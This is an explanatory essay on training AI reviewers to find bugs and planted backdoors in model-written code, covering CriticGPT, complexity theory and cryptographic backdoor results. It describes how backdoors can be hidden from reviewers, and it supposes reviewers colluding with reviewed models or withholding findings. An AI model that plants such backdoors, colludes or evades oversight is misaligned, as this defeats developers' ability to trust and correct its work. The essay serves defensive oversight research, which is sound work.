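# Using AI models to find bugs and backdoors in code written by other models

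## The proposal and the terms it uses

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a large share of software companies' code. Some of that code is wrong by accident, and some could be wrong on purpose if a model pursued aims its developers didn't intend (researchers call such a model misaligned). There is too much code for people to read closely. One proposal from AI safety research is to reward a second model for finding and explaining what is wrong with the code, so that a person only has to confirm the finding.

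The proposal is a loop:

1. One model, the writer, produces code for some task.
2. Another model, the reviewer, searches the code for flaws. When it finds one, it explains where the flaw is, what goes wrong and how to see it go wrong.
3. A person checks the explanation.
4. If the flaw is real, the developers reward the reviewer. In machine learning this means adjusting the model so that it becomes more likely to do the same kind of thing again. They can also penalise the writer.

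The writer and the reviewer may be two different models or two copies of the same model. Either way, the person reads a few explanations instead of all the code, which saves work only if step 3 is much easier than step 2.

### Flaws, tests and reports in one short function

Suppose a bank needs a function (a small named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns an answer) to decide whether a customer may withdraw money. The specification, meaning the statement of what the code is supposed to do, is one sentence: return True if the amount is greater than zero and no larger than the balance, and otherwise return False. A model writes this:

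```python
def may_withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount == 7319:
        return True
    return amount < balance
```

The last line contains two bugs. A bug is a place where a program accidentally does something other than what its specification requires. A customer with 100 in the account who wants all 100 gets False, because the writer used "smaller than" instead of "smaller than or equal to". A request for minus 50 gets True, because the code doesn't rule out negative amounts.

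The two lines above it are a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone deliberately hid in a program and that appears only under conditions they chose. Anyone who asks for exactly 7319 gets the money, whatever the balance. The input that sets off a backdoor is its trigger. Here the trigger is easy to see, but in a program of many thousands of lines, a writer could scatter the comparison over several files or disguise it as error handling. "Flaw" covers both bugs and backdoors, which is useful because running the code shows what it does but not whether anyone intended it.

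Programmers commonly defend against such flaws with unit tests and code review. A unit test is a small program that calls a function with chosen inputs and compares the result with the right answer. Two typical tests for this function would check that a customer with 100 may withdraw 30 but not 150, and the function passes both. Random tests would soon expose the problem with negative amounts but would probably miss the backdoor. A thousand random amounts between 1 and 1,000,000 have about a one in a thousand chance of including 7319, and even then the test reveals nothing unless the balance is below 7319. In code review, a second programmer reads a change before the team merges it (adds it to the shared code). The proposal is to have a model do this review.

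A good report on the first bug would read, "With a balance of 100 and an amount of 100, the function returns False, but the specification requires True." Anyone can run the function with those values and check the result. A witness is evidence like this, which a person can run or read to settle whether a reported flaw is real.

Two numbers measure a reviewer's performance. Recall is the share of the flaws present that it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose a reviewer files four reports on `may_withdraw`, which has three flaws. Two reports are correct (the exact-balance bug and the backdoor) and two are false (a crash when the balance is zero and a failure on very large numbers). Its recall is 67%, because it reported two of the three flaws, and its precision is 50%, because two of its four reports are correct. A reviewer can easily raise recall alone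 by flagging every line, or precision alone by reporting only the most blatant errors.

Developers need to set the reward in step 4 carefully. If they reward confirmed flaws without penalizing false alarms, the reviewer will learn to report many guesses; if they penalize false alarms heavily, it will learn to withhold findings it is unsure of. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to use both approaches in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He suggested training some reviewers with especially large penalties for false alarms and others with especially large penalties for missing weaknesses that were found in other ways. A warning from the first group would deserve attention even if people could not follow the argument, while warnings from the second would be useful to the extent that people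 could judge the explanations.

Recall is also hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary program contains. The count is known in the example above only because the example was written to contain three flaws. Researchers therefore often measure recall using planted flaws, which a person or a model puts into the code deliberately.

### Why human ratings alone fall short

Developers already train models on human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. Because people are slow, developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions in place of most human ratings. This works well where people can tell good answers from bad. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that people preferred answers from the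 company's InstructGPT models to those from a model a hundred times larger without such training, and that this had taken about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But OpenAI also wrote that RLHF has a fundamental limitation, because it assumes people can evaluate the work accurately, and gave finding all the flaws in a large codebase as an example of a task where they will be unable to.

The `may_withdraw` example shows what happens when raters miss flaws. A rater compares a correct version with a shorter one that has the exact-balance bug. Both pass the two unit tests, and the rater prefers the shorter one because it is easier to read. Training then unintentionally reinforces the shorter version, including its bug, because the rater could judge only whether the code looked right.

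A little algebra shows how good raters have to be. Let sound code earn a rating of *R*. Let flawed code earn *R* + *g* when the rater misses the flaw (it is shorter, or quicker to finish) and *R* − *c* when the rater catches it. If raters catch the flaw with probability *p*, the flawed code earns more on average whenever

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *c*).

If the penalty is nine times the gain, training favours the flawed code as long as raters catch fewer than one flaw in ten. For many ordinary bugs the gain *g* is probably close to zero, so training doesn't favour the bug, but it does little to remove it because raters so rarely penalise it. The worrying cases are those where the flaw itself produces the gain. Karnofsky gives the example of a program that corrupts the environment in which developers test it, so that it appears to perform better than it did. If the supervisor doesn't notice, training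 reinforces the model's habit of looking for tricks the supervisor will miss.

Developers can respond by raising the penalty, *c*, and Karnofsky suggested extra-large penalties for the kinds of misbehaviour that are hardest to detect. A reviewer raises *p*, the chance of getting caught. Karnofsky also argued that the reviewer need not catch everything, since even a small rise in that chance can greatly lower the returns to deception. The algebra supports this only near the threshold. In the example above, raising *p* from 8% to 12% changes which code training favours, but raising it from 1% to 5% does not.

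These arguments are all about incentives. Neither OpenAI's post nor Karnofsky's includes measurements of how often RLHF has actually taught a model to write worse code that looks better.

### How much code models write

The need for help with reading code is easier to quantify. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic develops Claude, so it is reporting on its own product, and its share is surely among the highest of any company.

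Published figures for other places are lower and older. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in April 2025 that the share at his company was about 30%. It also reported a study in the journal *Science* that found AI-written code in about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers had put on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with lower shares in other countries. The two figures are close, but this means little because one is an estimate of a company's internal code and the other is a count of functions in public projects. Both are probably too low for late 2026. In an analysis of how people use its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) had more than doubled since late 2025.

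In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But review time does depend on quantity, and reviewing every line as carefully as in 2024 would take roughly eight times as many hours. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck of AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

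Anthropic already uses an automated Claude reviewer to read proposed code changes before they merge. When the company ran this reviewer over its past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a recall of about one third on a hard sample, since good engineers had missed all of these bugs.

### Where the proposal comes from

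Methods that use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge well alone are commonly called scalable oversight. By 2018 researchers had proposed several such methods, including debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which people use one trained assistant to help them evaluate and train the next model.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried the simplest version, a model that writes criticism, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They assumed that judging the model's help is easier than judging the work itself, and gave the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. But their experiments used summaries of short texts and artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers. People who saw the model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.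 The model learned by imitating criticisms that people had written and was not rewarded for confirmed flaws, so step 4 of the loop was still missing.

Two months later, Karnofsky proposed a version he called "AI checks and balances", in which developers would train or prompt some models to flag and explain cases where other models deceive people. He argued that a reviewing model would not need to be smarter than people in general, as long as it shared whatever unusual abilities let the first model see an opportunity that people miss. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he argued for rewarding models that expose and patch security weaknesses. A model with its own aims might find a weakness and save it for later use. If it earns reward only for exposing and patching weaknesses, it does badly by keeping them secret, and even worse if competing reviewers may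 report them first.

Carl Shulman's conversations with Karnofsky had informed the 2022 post. In the first part of an interview that Patel published on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, Shulman proposed training a model to slip backdoors into programs, with a reward for getting one through and a penalty for getting caught. The developers would then know which programs contain a backdoor, and they could produce any number of examples of a model deceiving as well as it can. Shulman wanted the examples mainly for testing "lie detectors" that read a model's internal state, but they would be just as useful to a code reviewer. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel asked whether the plan depended on problems that human researchers could have solved alone. Shulman said no, because people can confirm much more than they can do themselves.

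In July 2023 Jan Leike, who had co-written the OpenAI paper and was co-leading the company's team on aligning superintelligent AI, described the version closest to the loop above. He told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that people are notoriously bad at finding bugs, but that once a critique model has pointed one out, they can much more easily agree that it is a bug. To measure the benefit, he proposed planting a subtle flaw in a piece of work, showing people either the original or the flawed copy at random, and counting how often they find the flaw with and without the model's help. OpenAI later trained such a model for code, called CriticGPT.

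These texts agree closely, but they come from two small groups. Leike also co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 post, and Karnofsky drew heavily on Shulman. Their agreement reflects one line of thought developed over about a year and should not count as several independent endorsements.

### What the proposal needs

The loop fails if people cannot check the reports. Filan raised the concern to Leike that people who are poor judges of code may also be poor judges of criticism, so a reviewer rewarded for their approval could learn to write criticism that merely sounds right. The reviewer would then repeat the failure of RLHF. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and said that researchers should measure the effect by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight flags it. A witness helps a great deal because a person can run `may_withdraw` with 100 and 100 without trusting anybody.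 It helps less when the specification is loose. Leike pointed out that people usually write specifications in ordinary language, which can make it ambiguous whether something is a bug. If the bank had asked only for a function that "stops customers from overdrawing", people could disagree about whether the function's handling of the negative amount was a bug.

The reviewer also has to be able to find the flaws. Leike argued that a model presumably knows about any backdoor it plants, so another copy of the same model should be able to point it out. But the second copy would not remember where the first hid the backdoor. Although it has the same skills and would think of the same hiding places, in a large codebase it would still have to search.

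Finally, the reviewer has to report what it finds. It may fail to do so unintentionally, since a model can sometimes tell flawed work from sound work yet not name the flaw when asked for a critique (the discriminator-critique gap). It may also withhold a finding deliberately. Karnofsky worried that reviewers might collude with the models they review, passing up a reward now because they expect to do better if people never learn of the problem. Steps 3 and 4 offer little protection against this, because they begin only when the reviewer has reported something. A person can run the code to catch a false report of a flaw, but a report that lists no flaws comes with nothing to run.

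## Is checking code easier than writing it?

Defenders of the proposal often put its central assumption as a slogan, "verification is easier than generation". For code, the slogan covers four different tasks:

- writing a program that does what the specification asks
- finding a flaw in a program
- confirming a flaw that someone has reported
- confirming that a program has no flaws

In the loop, one model writes code, another finds flaws, and a person confirms the flaws it reports. No step confirms that the code is free of flaws, which is what the bank would most like to know. The slogan that checking is easier than writing is most believable when it means that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, and much less believable when it means that confirming somebody else's program has no flaws is easier than writing a program. Much of the dispute about the slogan comes from people who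 have different pairs of tasks in mind.

### One input or every input

Let *P* be a program, *x* an input and *P*(*x*) the program's answer. Write *S*(*x*, *P*(*x*)) for the statement that the specification allows this answer. The two possible verdicts on the program are then:

*P* has a flaw: there is some *x* for which *S*(*x*, *P*(*x*)) is false.

*P* has no flaw: for every *x*, *S*(*x*, *P*(*x*)) is true.

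A single input *x* on which a program fails, called a witness, is enough to prove that the program has a flaw. Proving that it has no flaw means showing that it works correctly on all inputs, so a million successful tests are not enough unless they cover every possible input.

Suppose the bank adds a payment reference to each withdrawal request, a number of 64 binary digits (bits). The writer repairs the two bugs in `may_withdraw` but moves the backdoor to the reference:

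```python
def may_withdraw(balance, amount, reference):
    if reference == 0x9F3A61C7D2045BE8:
        return True
    return 0 < amount <= balance
```

The long constant is a 64-bit number, one of 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) possible references. A tester who knows nothing about the code and tries a million references a second on a request that the bank should refuse would need about 585,000 years to try them all, so a year of testing would have a one in 585,000 chance of hitting the trigger. Someone who knows the value can show the bug in one run, because with a balance of 0, an amount of 50 and that reference, the function returns True when the specification requires False.

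A million machines could test all the references in about seven months, but each extra bit doubles the work. If the writer used a 128-bit reference, blind testing would again be out of reach, while confirming the report would still take one run.

Someone who reads the source code may not need the million machines either. The comparison is in the second line, and a withdrawal function has no obvious reason to treat one reference differently from all the others. So the difficulty of finding this flaw depends on how the reviewer searches. Blind testing is hopeless, while reading the code takes seconds. Disguising the comparison could make reading take much longer, but it would hardly affect how difficult the flaw is to confirm.

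### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they need, has a precise version of this difference. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding that evidence may take far longer.

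A standard example is 3-SAT, which Saunders and colleagues also used as one of the artificial tasks for their critique models. The input is a logical formula made of many short clauses, and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. No known method does this quickly for all formulas. But if a model proposes an assignment that fails, a critic only has to name one false clause, and anyone can check that clause quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

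Deciding whether a program has a flaw is an NP problem if the inputs have a limited length, the program runs quickly, and a computer can quickly compare an output with the specification. An input that triggers the flaw is evidence that can be checked quickly. Deciding whether a program has no flaw is a co-NP problem, which means that every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. Most researchers suspect that NP and co-NP are different classes. If they are, some correct programs have no short proof of correctness, though many others do.

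Saunders and colleagues used these classes in an appendix to argue that criticism is a natural kind of help to ask of a model. They compared people to machines that can only do polynomial-time work, and trained models to machines with unlimited computing power. The question is which problems the two can solve together:

1. If a model learns by imitating people, it can only learn to solve problems in P, because a person has to solve each problem to demonstrate the solution.
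2. If people rate the model's answers, as in RLHF, the pair can reach NP and co-NP. The model finds the answer and the person only checks it.
3. If a second model helps with the rating, the pair can go a level higher, to problems that ask whether there is an answer with no recognizable criticism. The person now only has to recognise a valid criticism when the second model presents one.

Adding further rounds, with models that criticise the criticisms, raises the level again.

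Writing correct code has the form in the third step. The developers want a program *P* such that *S*(*x*, *P*(*x*)) is true for every input *x*. The writer proposes *P*, the reviewer looks for an *x* that breaks it, and the person only has to judge *S*(*x*, *P*(*x*)) for that one *x*. This is probably the cleanest argument for the proposal, but it depends heavily on the assumption of unlimited computing power. A reviewer with unlimited power would find a breaking input whenever one exists, so if it found none, the program would be correct. An actual reviewer stops after a limited search, so it can miss one. The theory also describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows as inputs get longer, which is little guide to the difficulty of an ordinary program at a bank.

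The same paper makes a more practical argument about security, which Saunders and colleagues called highly speculative. If no person has discovered a common kind of vulnerability, people who label code as safe or unsafe will label the affected code as safe, and a model that learns from those labels will repeat the mistake. But people might still recognise the vulnerability if a critic showed it to them. A critic that learned to predict which criticisms people could confirm might therefore point out a flaw that appears in none of the labels. Saunders and colleagues added that there may be vulnerabilities a model cannot explain to people, and the critic would not have this advantage for those.

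They also expected the gap in difficulty between producing an answer and judging it to vary from task to task. Their example is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Checking a hash takes as much work as producing it, because the checker has to calculate it again. Recovering the data from a hash is very hard, but checking a proposed recovery takes only one calculation.

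### A program that halts

The halting problem supplies a counterexample to the slogan in its general form. Anyone can write a program that halts (finishes running), since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But no method can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it halts. Suppose somebody had such a method, called `halts`. Then a programmer could write this:

```python
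def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

The function `contrary` calls `halts` to check whether a program halts when given its own text as input. If `halts` returns yes, `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns no, `contrary` stops at once. When `contrary` runs on its own text, the result from `halts` is therefore wrong either way, so a `halts` function that is correct for every program cannot exist.

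Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's output, not on how the code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can determine for every program whether it has that property. Examples include whether a program ever approves an overdraft and, for almost any specification, whether a program meets it.

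These results matter less for code review than they seem to, because they concern a single method that must handle every possible program, with inputs of any length. `may_withdraw` has no loops and, with numbers of fixed size, finitely many inputs, so a computer could check it completely by trying them all, but that would take 585,000 years. The halting example also compares two different tasks. The writer can choose any program that halts, while the checker must deal with whatever program arrives, including one designed to be confusing.

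Checking something can be harder than making it when the checker lacks evidence that the maker has. For example, anyone with a computer can pick two large prime numbers and multiply them, but nobody knows a quick way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the maker also provides the factors, checking is easy.

The usual reply to the halting example is that a checker doesn't have to determine whether every program is sound. It can reject a program that is too confusing to check and ask for another, or for the same program with an explanation. To pass, a writer will then use loops that run a fixed number of times and other code whose behaviour is obvious. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because the theorem applies to checkers that are right about every program, and this one may reject sound programs. Many websites already work this way. It is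 hard to tell whether HTML (the language of web pages) submitted by a user is harmless, so the sites accept only a much simpler formatting language in which users can do little harm.

### What it costs to reject sound code

The reply is a good one, but turning away sound programs has a price. Let *q* be the share of submitted programs that are sound, *s* the chance that the checker accepts a sound program and *e* the chance that it accepts a flawed one. If each submission is independent of the others, the writer needs on average

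1 / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*e*)

submissions before the checker accepts one, and the share of accepted programs that are flawed is

(1 − *q*)*e* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*e*).

Suppose nine in ten submissions are sound, and the checker accepts half of the sound programs and one in a hundred of the flawed ones. The writer needs about 2.2 submissions per accepted program, and about one accepted program in 450 is flawed, compared with one in ten without checking. The extra submissions add little time if the writer is a model that produces a new version in minutes.

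A stricter checker doesn't automatically make the accepted code safer. If both acceptance rates fall by a factor of ten, to one sound program in twenty and one flawed program in a thousand, the writer needs about 22 submissions to get one accepted. The share of flawed programs among those accepted stays the same, because the ratio between the two rates hasn't changed. A rule against long functions, for example, would reject plenty of code, but it would make the accepted code safer only if flawed programs broke it more often than sound ones.

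The calculation gets worse if the writer is hostile. If every submission contains a backdoor, so does every program the checker accepts, and each "try again" gives the writer another attempt. If each attempt has a one in a hundred chance of getting past the checker, the writer succeeds about 3% of the time when the developers stop after three attempts, and about 63% of the time when they allow a hundred. Developers who use this reply therefore need to limit the number of attempts. They should also treat confirmed backdoors very differently from confusing code, because it makes little sense to ask the same writer for another version after finding a backdoor.

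Rejecting code that is hard to read also has a drawback that better checking can't remove. Some sound code is hard to read for good reasons, for example because a programmer rearranged it to run faster. A company that rejects all such code gets slower programs and may come under pressure from less careful competitors. I would guess that this drawback is small for a withdrawal function and considerable for the software that trains large models, though it probably varies a lot between codebases.

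Rejection also works only when the checker notices that it doesn't understand the code. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) distinguished code that leaves a reviewer unsure from code that a reviewer confidently but wrongly approves. Reviewers can send back code they are unsure about, so the danger lies in the confident mistakes. The commenter thought good reviewers rarely make them, but gave no figures. Training models on human approval favours code that looks right, so it could shift their flaws toward the kind that reviewers confidently miss.

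### Whether "easier" means "easy"

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that post to explain why he disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about handing work over to AI. He uses "delta" to mean a small difference in belief that accounts for most of a larger disagreement. His best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than the slogan. Wentworth thinks that view is almost certainly wrong.

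Wentworth's main evidence comes from the objects in his own house. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these defects, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the work people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way, because they don't know what to look for.

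In one case from the discussion below the post, someone building an app pays a contractor for one part of it and gets back a large chunk of C code. The buyer needs to know whether the code does what they want and is free of security holes. Tools for formal proof exist, but stating what the buyer wants precisely enough for such a tool can take as much work as writing the code. In another case, a product works only if all of a hundred workers do their parts correctly, and when it fails, none of them can easily tell whose part was to blame. The equivalent in code is a witness that shows a whole program failing without showing where, which would confirm the flaw but leave the developers with most of the work of repairing it.

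Critics of the post objected that "easier" doesn't mean "easy". A refrigerator may have hidden defects, but that counts against the slogan only if designing a better refrigerator would take less effort than noticing them. One reader suggested asking whether evaluating a thing is easier than producing something equally complex. A buyer with an hour for research will miss defects that a month of research would reveal, but may still do far better by buying a refrigerator than by building one.

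Others objected that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who does not think that checking is easy in general. They gave the example of hiring, where Christiano accepts that it is hard to judge whether someone is good at a job. Wentworth had presented his account as a guess about Christiano's view, so the correction doesn't refute Wentworth's own position, but the post is not good evidence of what Christiano believes.

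Another objection is that complexity theory deals only with problems that somebody has stated exactly. "Which refrigerator is best for me?" has no specification, so nobody can write it down as a computation, although participants in the discussion treated it as a problem outside NP. Complexity theory applies better to code, but only to the extent that the code's specification is exact.

Most of Wentworth's examples describe people who fail to notice defects, and in the loop, noticing them is the reviewer's job. A buyer who could never have found a faulty thermostat can still confirm a report that the refrigerator is four degrees too warm. So his examples bear mainly on finding flaws and on confirming that there are none. They cast doubt on confirming reported flaws only when the buyer can't say what counts as a defect. But people who share his pessimism reply that if one property of a system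 is both essential for safety and hard to check, it doesn't help that all the others are easy to check. For example, finding and fixing forty ordinary bugs in the bank's software would not make a single backdoor any less harmful.

The loop depends on people usually being able to confirm a correct report of a flaw, even when the flaw was extremely hard to find. Defenders of the slogan have challenged critics to produce software with a real vulnerability that is hard to confirm once somebody points it out. Critics reply that such examples would go unnoticed even if they were common, because people who met one would fail to confirm it and move on. They add that juries often seem unable to tell which of two lawyers has the better argument. This reply is reasonable for flaws that a person has to judge from an argument, but it has much less force when there is a witness to run, because whether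 the withdrawal goes through doesn't depend on the skill of the person watching.

### Backdoors that only a key can reveal

Cryptography shows that finding a backdoor can be much harder than confirming one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

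One backdoor construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The company adds a signature check alongside the ordinary model. The check treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Otherwise, the model works normally. Planting this backdoor takes little effort, since it works for any classifier and doesn't need the training data. To find a trigger, someone would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, even if they have the full description of the model and have seen other people's triggers.

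Someone who inspects the model may still see the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it, and they noted that an inspector might work out that the model has a backdoor. Their other construction hides the backdoor even from inspection, for certain simple networks. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with access to all the weights (the numbers that training sets) and all the training data, unless the tester can solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept. Their proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and doesn't show that the same method works for a large language model.

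In both constructions, whoever holds the key can demonstrate the backdoor by using it to alter an application that the model refuses. Anyone can then watch the model approve the altered version. Doing this once would not prove bad intent, because ordinary classifiers also make mistakes on slightly altered inputs. Doing it on demand, for any application the bank chooses, would be much stronger evidence.

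The bank might still hope to catch the backdoor at the moment somebody uses it, when the altered application is in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game, in work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano then worked:

1. An attacker chooses an ordinary function, which answers 0 or 1 to each input.
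2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function that almost always agrees with the original but gives the opposite answer on the trigger.
4. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can win this game only because the trigger is chosen at random in step 2. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could pick two functions that differ on one input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

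A defender with unlimited computing time can win if the share of inputs on which the two functions differ is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a set of functions is. The defender trains several new functions on samples of the suspect function's answers and takes a majority vote among them on the given input. The samples will rarely include the trigger, so the vote predicts the original function's answer. If the suspect function's answer differs from the vote, that reveals the backdoor.

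The result reverses for a defender with realistic computing time. Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who can use any reasonably small circuit (a program made of simple logical steps) can defeat every such defender. The original function's answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and the altered function gives the same answers except on the trigger. The attacker passes both through an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that its workings become unreadable. Even with the program and the trigger, the defender can do barely better than guess whether the program was altered.

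A person can still confirm a reported flaw despite this proof, provided the specification is independent of the code. The defender in this game has the trigger but can't tell that anything is wrong, because they have no specification. The answer on the trigger is 0 where it should have been 1, and without the key either answer looks random. Someone with the key can calculate the right answer and compare. The bank can make that comparison from the start, because its specification gives the right answer for every request. The proof does show that a trigger is of little use when there is nothing to compare the answer with.

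In a short talk on these results, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) called the role of the key a silver lining, because a defender who could see how the attacker built the function could win. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* likewise suggests using information from the whole training process to detect a model that behaves well only during training. For code, the closest equivalent would be a complete record of the writer's work, including drafts and reasoning, although a hostile writer might keep the important part out of the record.

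*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat for trained models when attackers can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. If the model can learn that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, rules that were easy to install were also easy to reconstruct, and a rule that was cryptographically hard to reconstruct couldn't be installed. The defender first needs examples of triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part in practice. The result doesn't apply to backdoors in code written by a model, because the model writes every line of the program directly instead of training it on examples.

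### What carries over to readable source code

A writer could put a cryptographic backdoor into ordinary code in a few lines. Suppose `may_withdraw` accepts long references and contains this:

```python
    if sha256(reference) == SAVED_FINGERPRINT:
        return True
```

The writer has stored the `sha256` hash of one long random reference. A reviewer can see the check in these lines but can't work out which reference passes it, so it can't supply the usual kind of witness. Anyone who knows the reference, including the writer, can prove the backdoor exists by running the code once.

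The reviewer can still usefully report that this branch approves withdrawals without checking the balance, and that nothing in the specification calls for it. A person can confirm the missing check by reading two lines. The bank can then delete the branch without learning the trigger. No honest customer will notice, because nobody without the secret could have found a request that the branch affects. The signature check in Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction would be about as conspicuous in source code. So would obfuscated code, which the bank could reject simply for being unreadable.

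The bank can't treat a neural network this way. ARC points out that most trained networks are still largely unreadable to the people who study them, so a rule against unreadable parts would reject honest and backdoored networks alike. The impossibility results are strongest when rejecting what one can't understand would mean rejecting everything, which is mostly not the case for ordinary source code.

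Readable code can still hide a rare case from a simple inspection. Christiano and colleagues showed that defending against backdoors is easy for decision trees, which are programs that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree can single out a rare trigger only by putting it through unusually many questions, so the defender only has to count the questions a given input went through. The equivalent for code would be to look for branches that almost no input reaches, such as one that runs only when the input matches a 64-bit constant.

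But they also describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that defeats this kind of check. It differs from a simple formula on exactly one input, which for 64-bit inputs means one in 18 billion billion. Yet no step in it looks unusual, because on random inputs every step receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A reviewer can find the rare case by rearranging and simplifying the formula, but not by looking only for rarely used branches. Such a formula would probably look odd in a withdrawal function, but it might not in code rearranged for speed.

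Some programs also legitimately contain parts that a reviewer can't read, such as encryption keys, compressed data or the weights of a small trained model. If the bank's function passes each request to a neural network that detects fraud, a reviewer can read every line of the function and confirm that it calls the network correctly, but the backdoor could still be in the network's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues' results apply in full there, for the kinds of network they studied.

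## Training a reviewer on planted flaws

Training rewards the reviewer for reporting real flaws, so someone has to judge a very large number of reports. This is hard on ordinary code because the raters don't know which flaws it contains. When a report lists two small problems, they can't tell whether it covers everything or misses a more serious one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes further difficulties: raters' preferences depend partly on style, raters struggle to check obscure claims, and many pieces of code have no severe flaw, so comparing reports on them teaches a reviewer little.

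Planted flaws solve much of this problem. Someone who changes `<=` to `<` in a correct version of `may_withdraw` knows that a good report has to mention a customer withdrawing the whole balance, and can check any report for this within seconds. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more about which of two reports they preferred when the code had a planted bug and a written description of it. Planting helps less with the rest of the report. If the reviewer also claims that the function crashes on large numbers, the person who planted the bug has to check that claim like anyone else.

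### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT was the first full trial of this approach. It dates from June 2024 and was a version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. The training went as follows:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote for a user and edits it to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
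3. The contractor runs an existing reviewer on the altered code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
4. The contractor ranks three model-written reports (critiques) alongside their own description. They also rate whether each one mentions the planted bug, misses other serious problems, or contains invented problems or nitpicks (trivial complaints).
5. OpenAI trains a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
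6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the reviewer so that its critiques score higher with the reward model.

Step 3 stops contractors from planting bugs that are too easy to find. OpenAI didn't enforce it strictly, but McAleese and colleagues reported that the step made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the reviewer in this step twice during the project, so contractors had to get their bugs past progressively better reviewers.

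The reward in step 6 is weaker than the original proposal's reward, which depends on a person confirming the flaw. A critique that names the planted bug and adds two plausible but false complaints could still score well if contractors don't recognise the complaints as false.

After training, OpenAI added a search step to produce longer critiques. CriticGPT's critiques consist of highlighted passages of code, each with a comment. The search forces the model to start a new highlight and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces another highlight in each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

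reward-model score + *m* × number of highlighted passages,

where *m* is a length modifier that the developers choose. If *m* is zero, an extra comment helps only when it raises the reward model's score. With a larger *m*, a critique with one more comment can win even if its reward-model score is lower by almost *m*. Developers can therefore make the reviewer more or less cautious without retraining it. For the main results, they chose a setting that gave four highlights per critique on average.

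### How well CriticGPT worked

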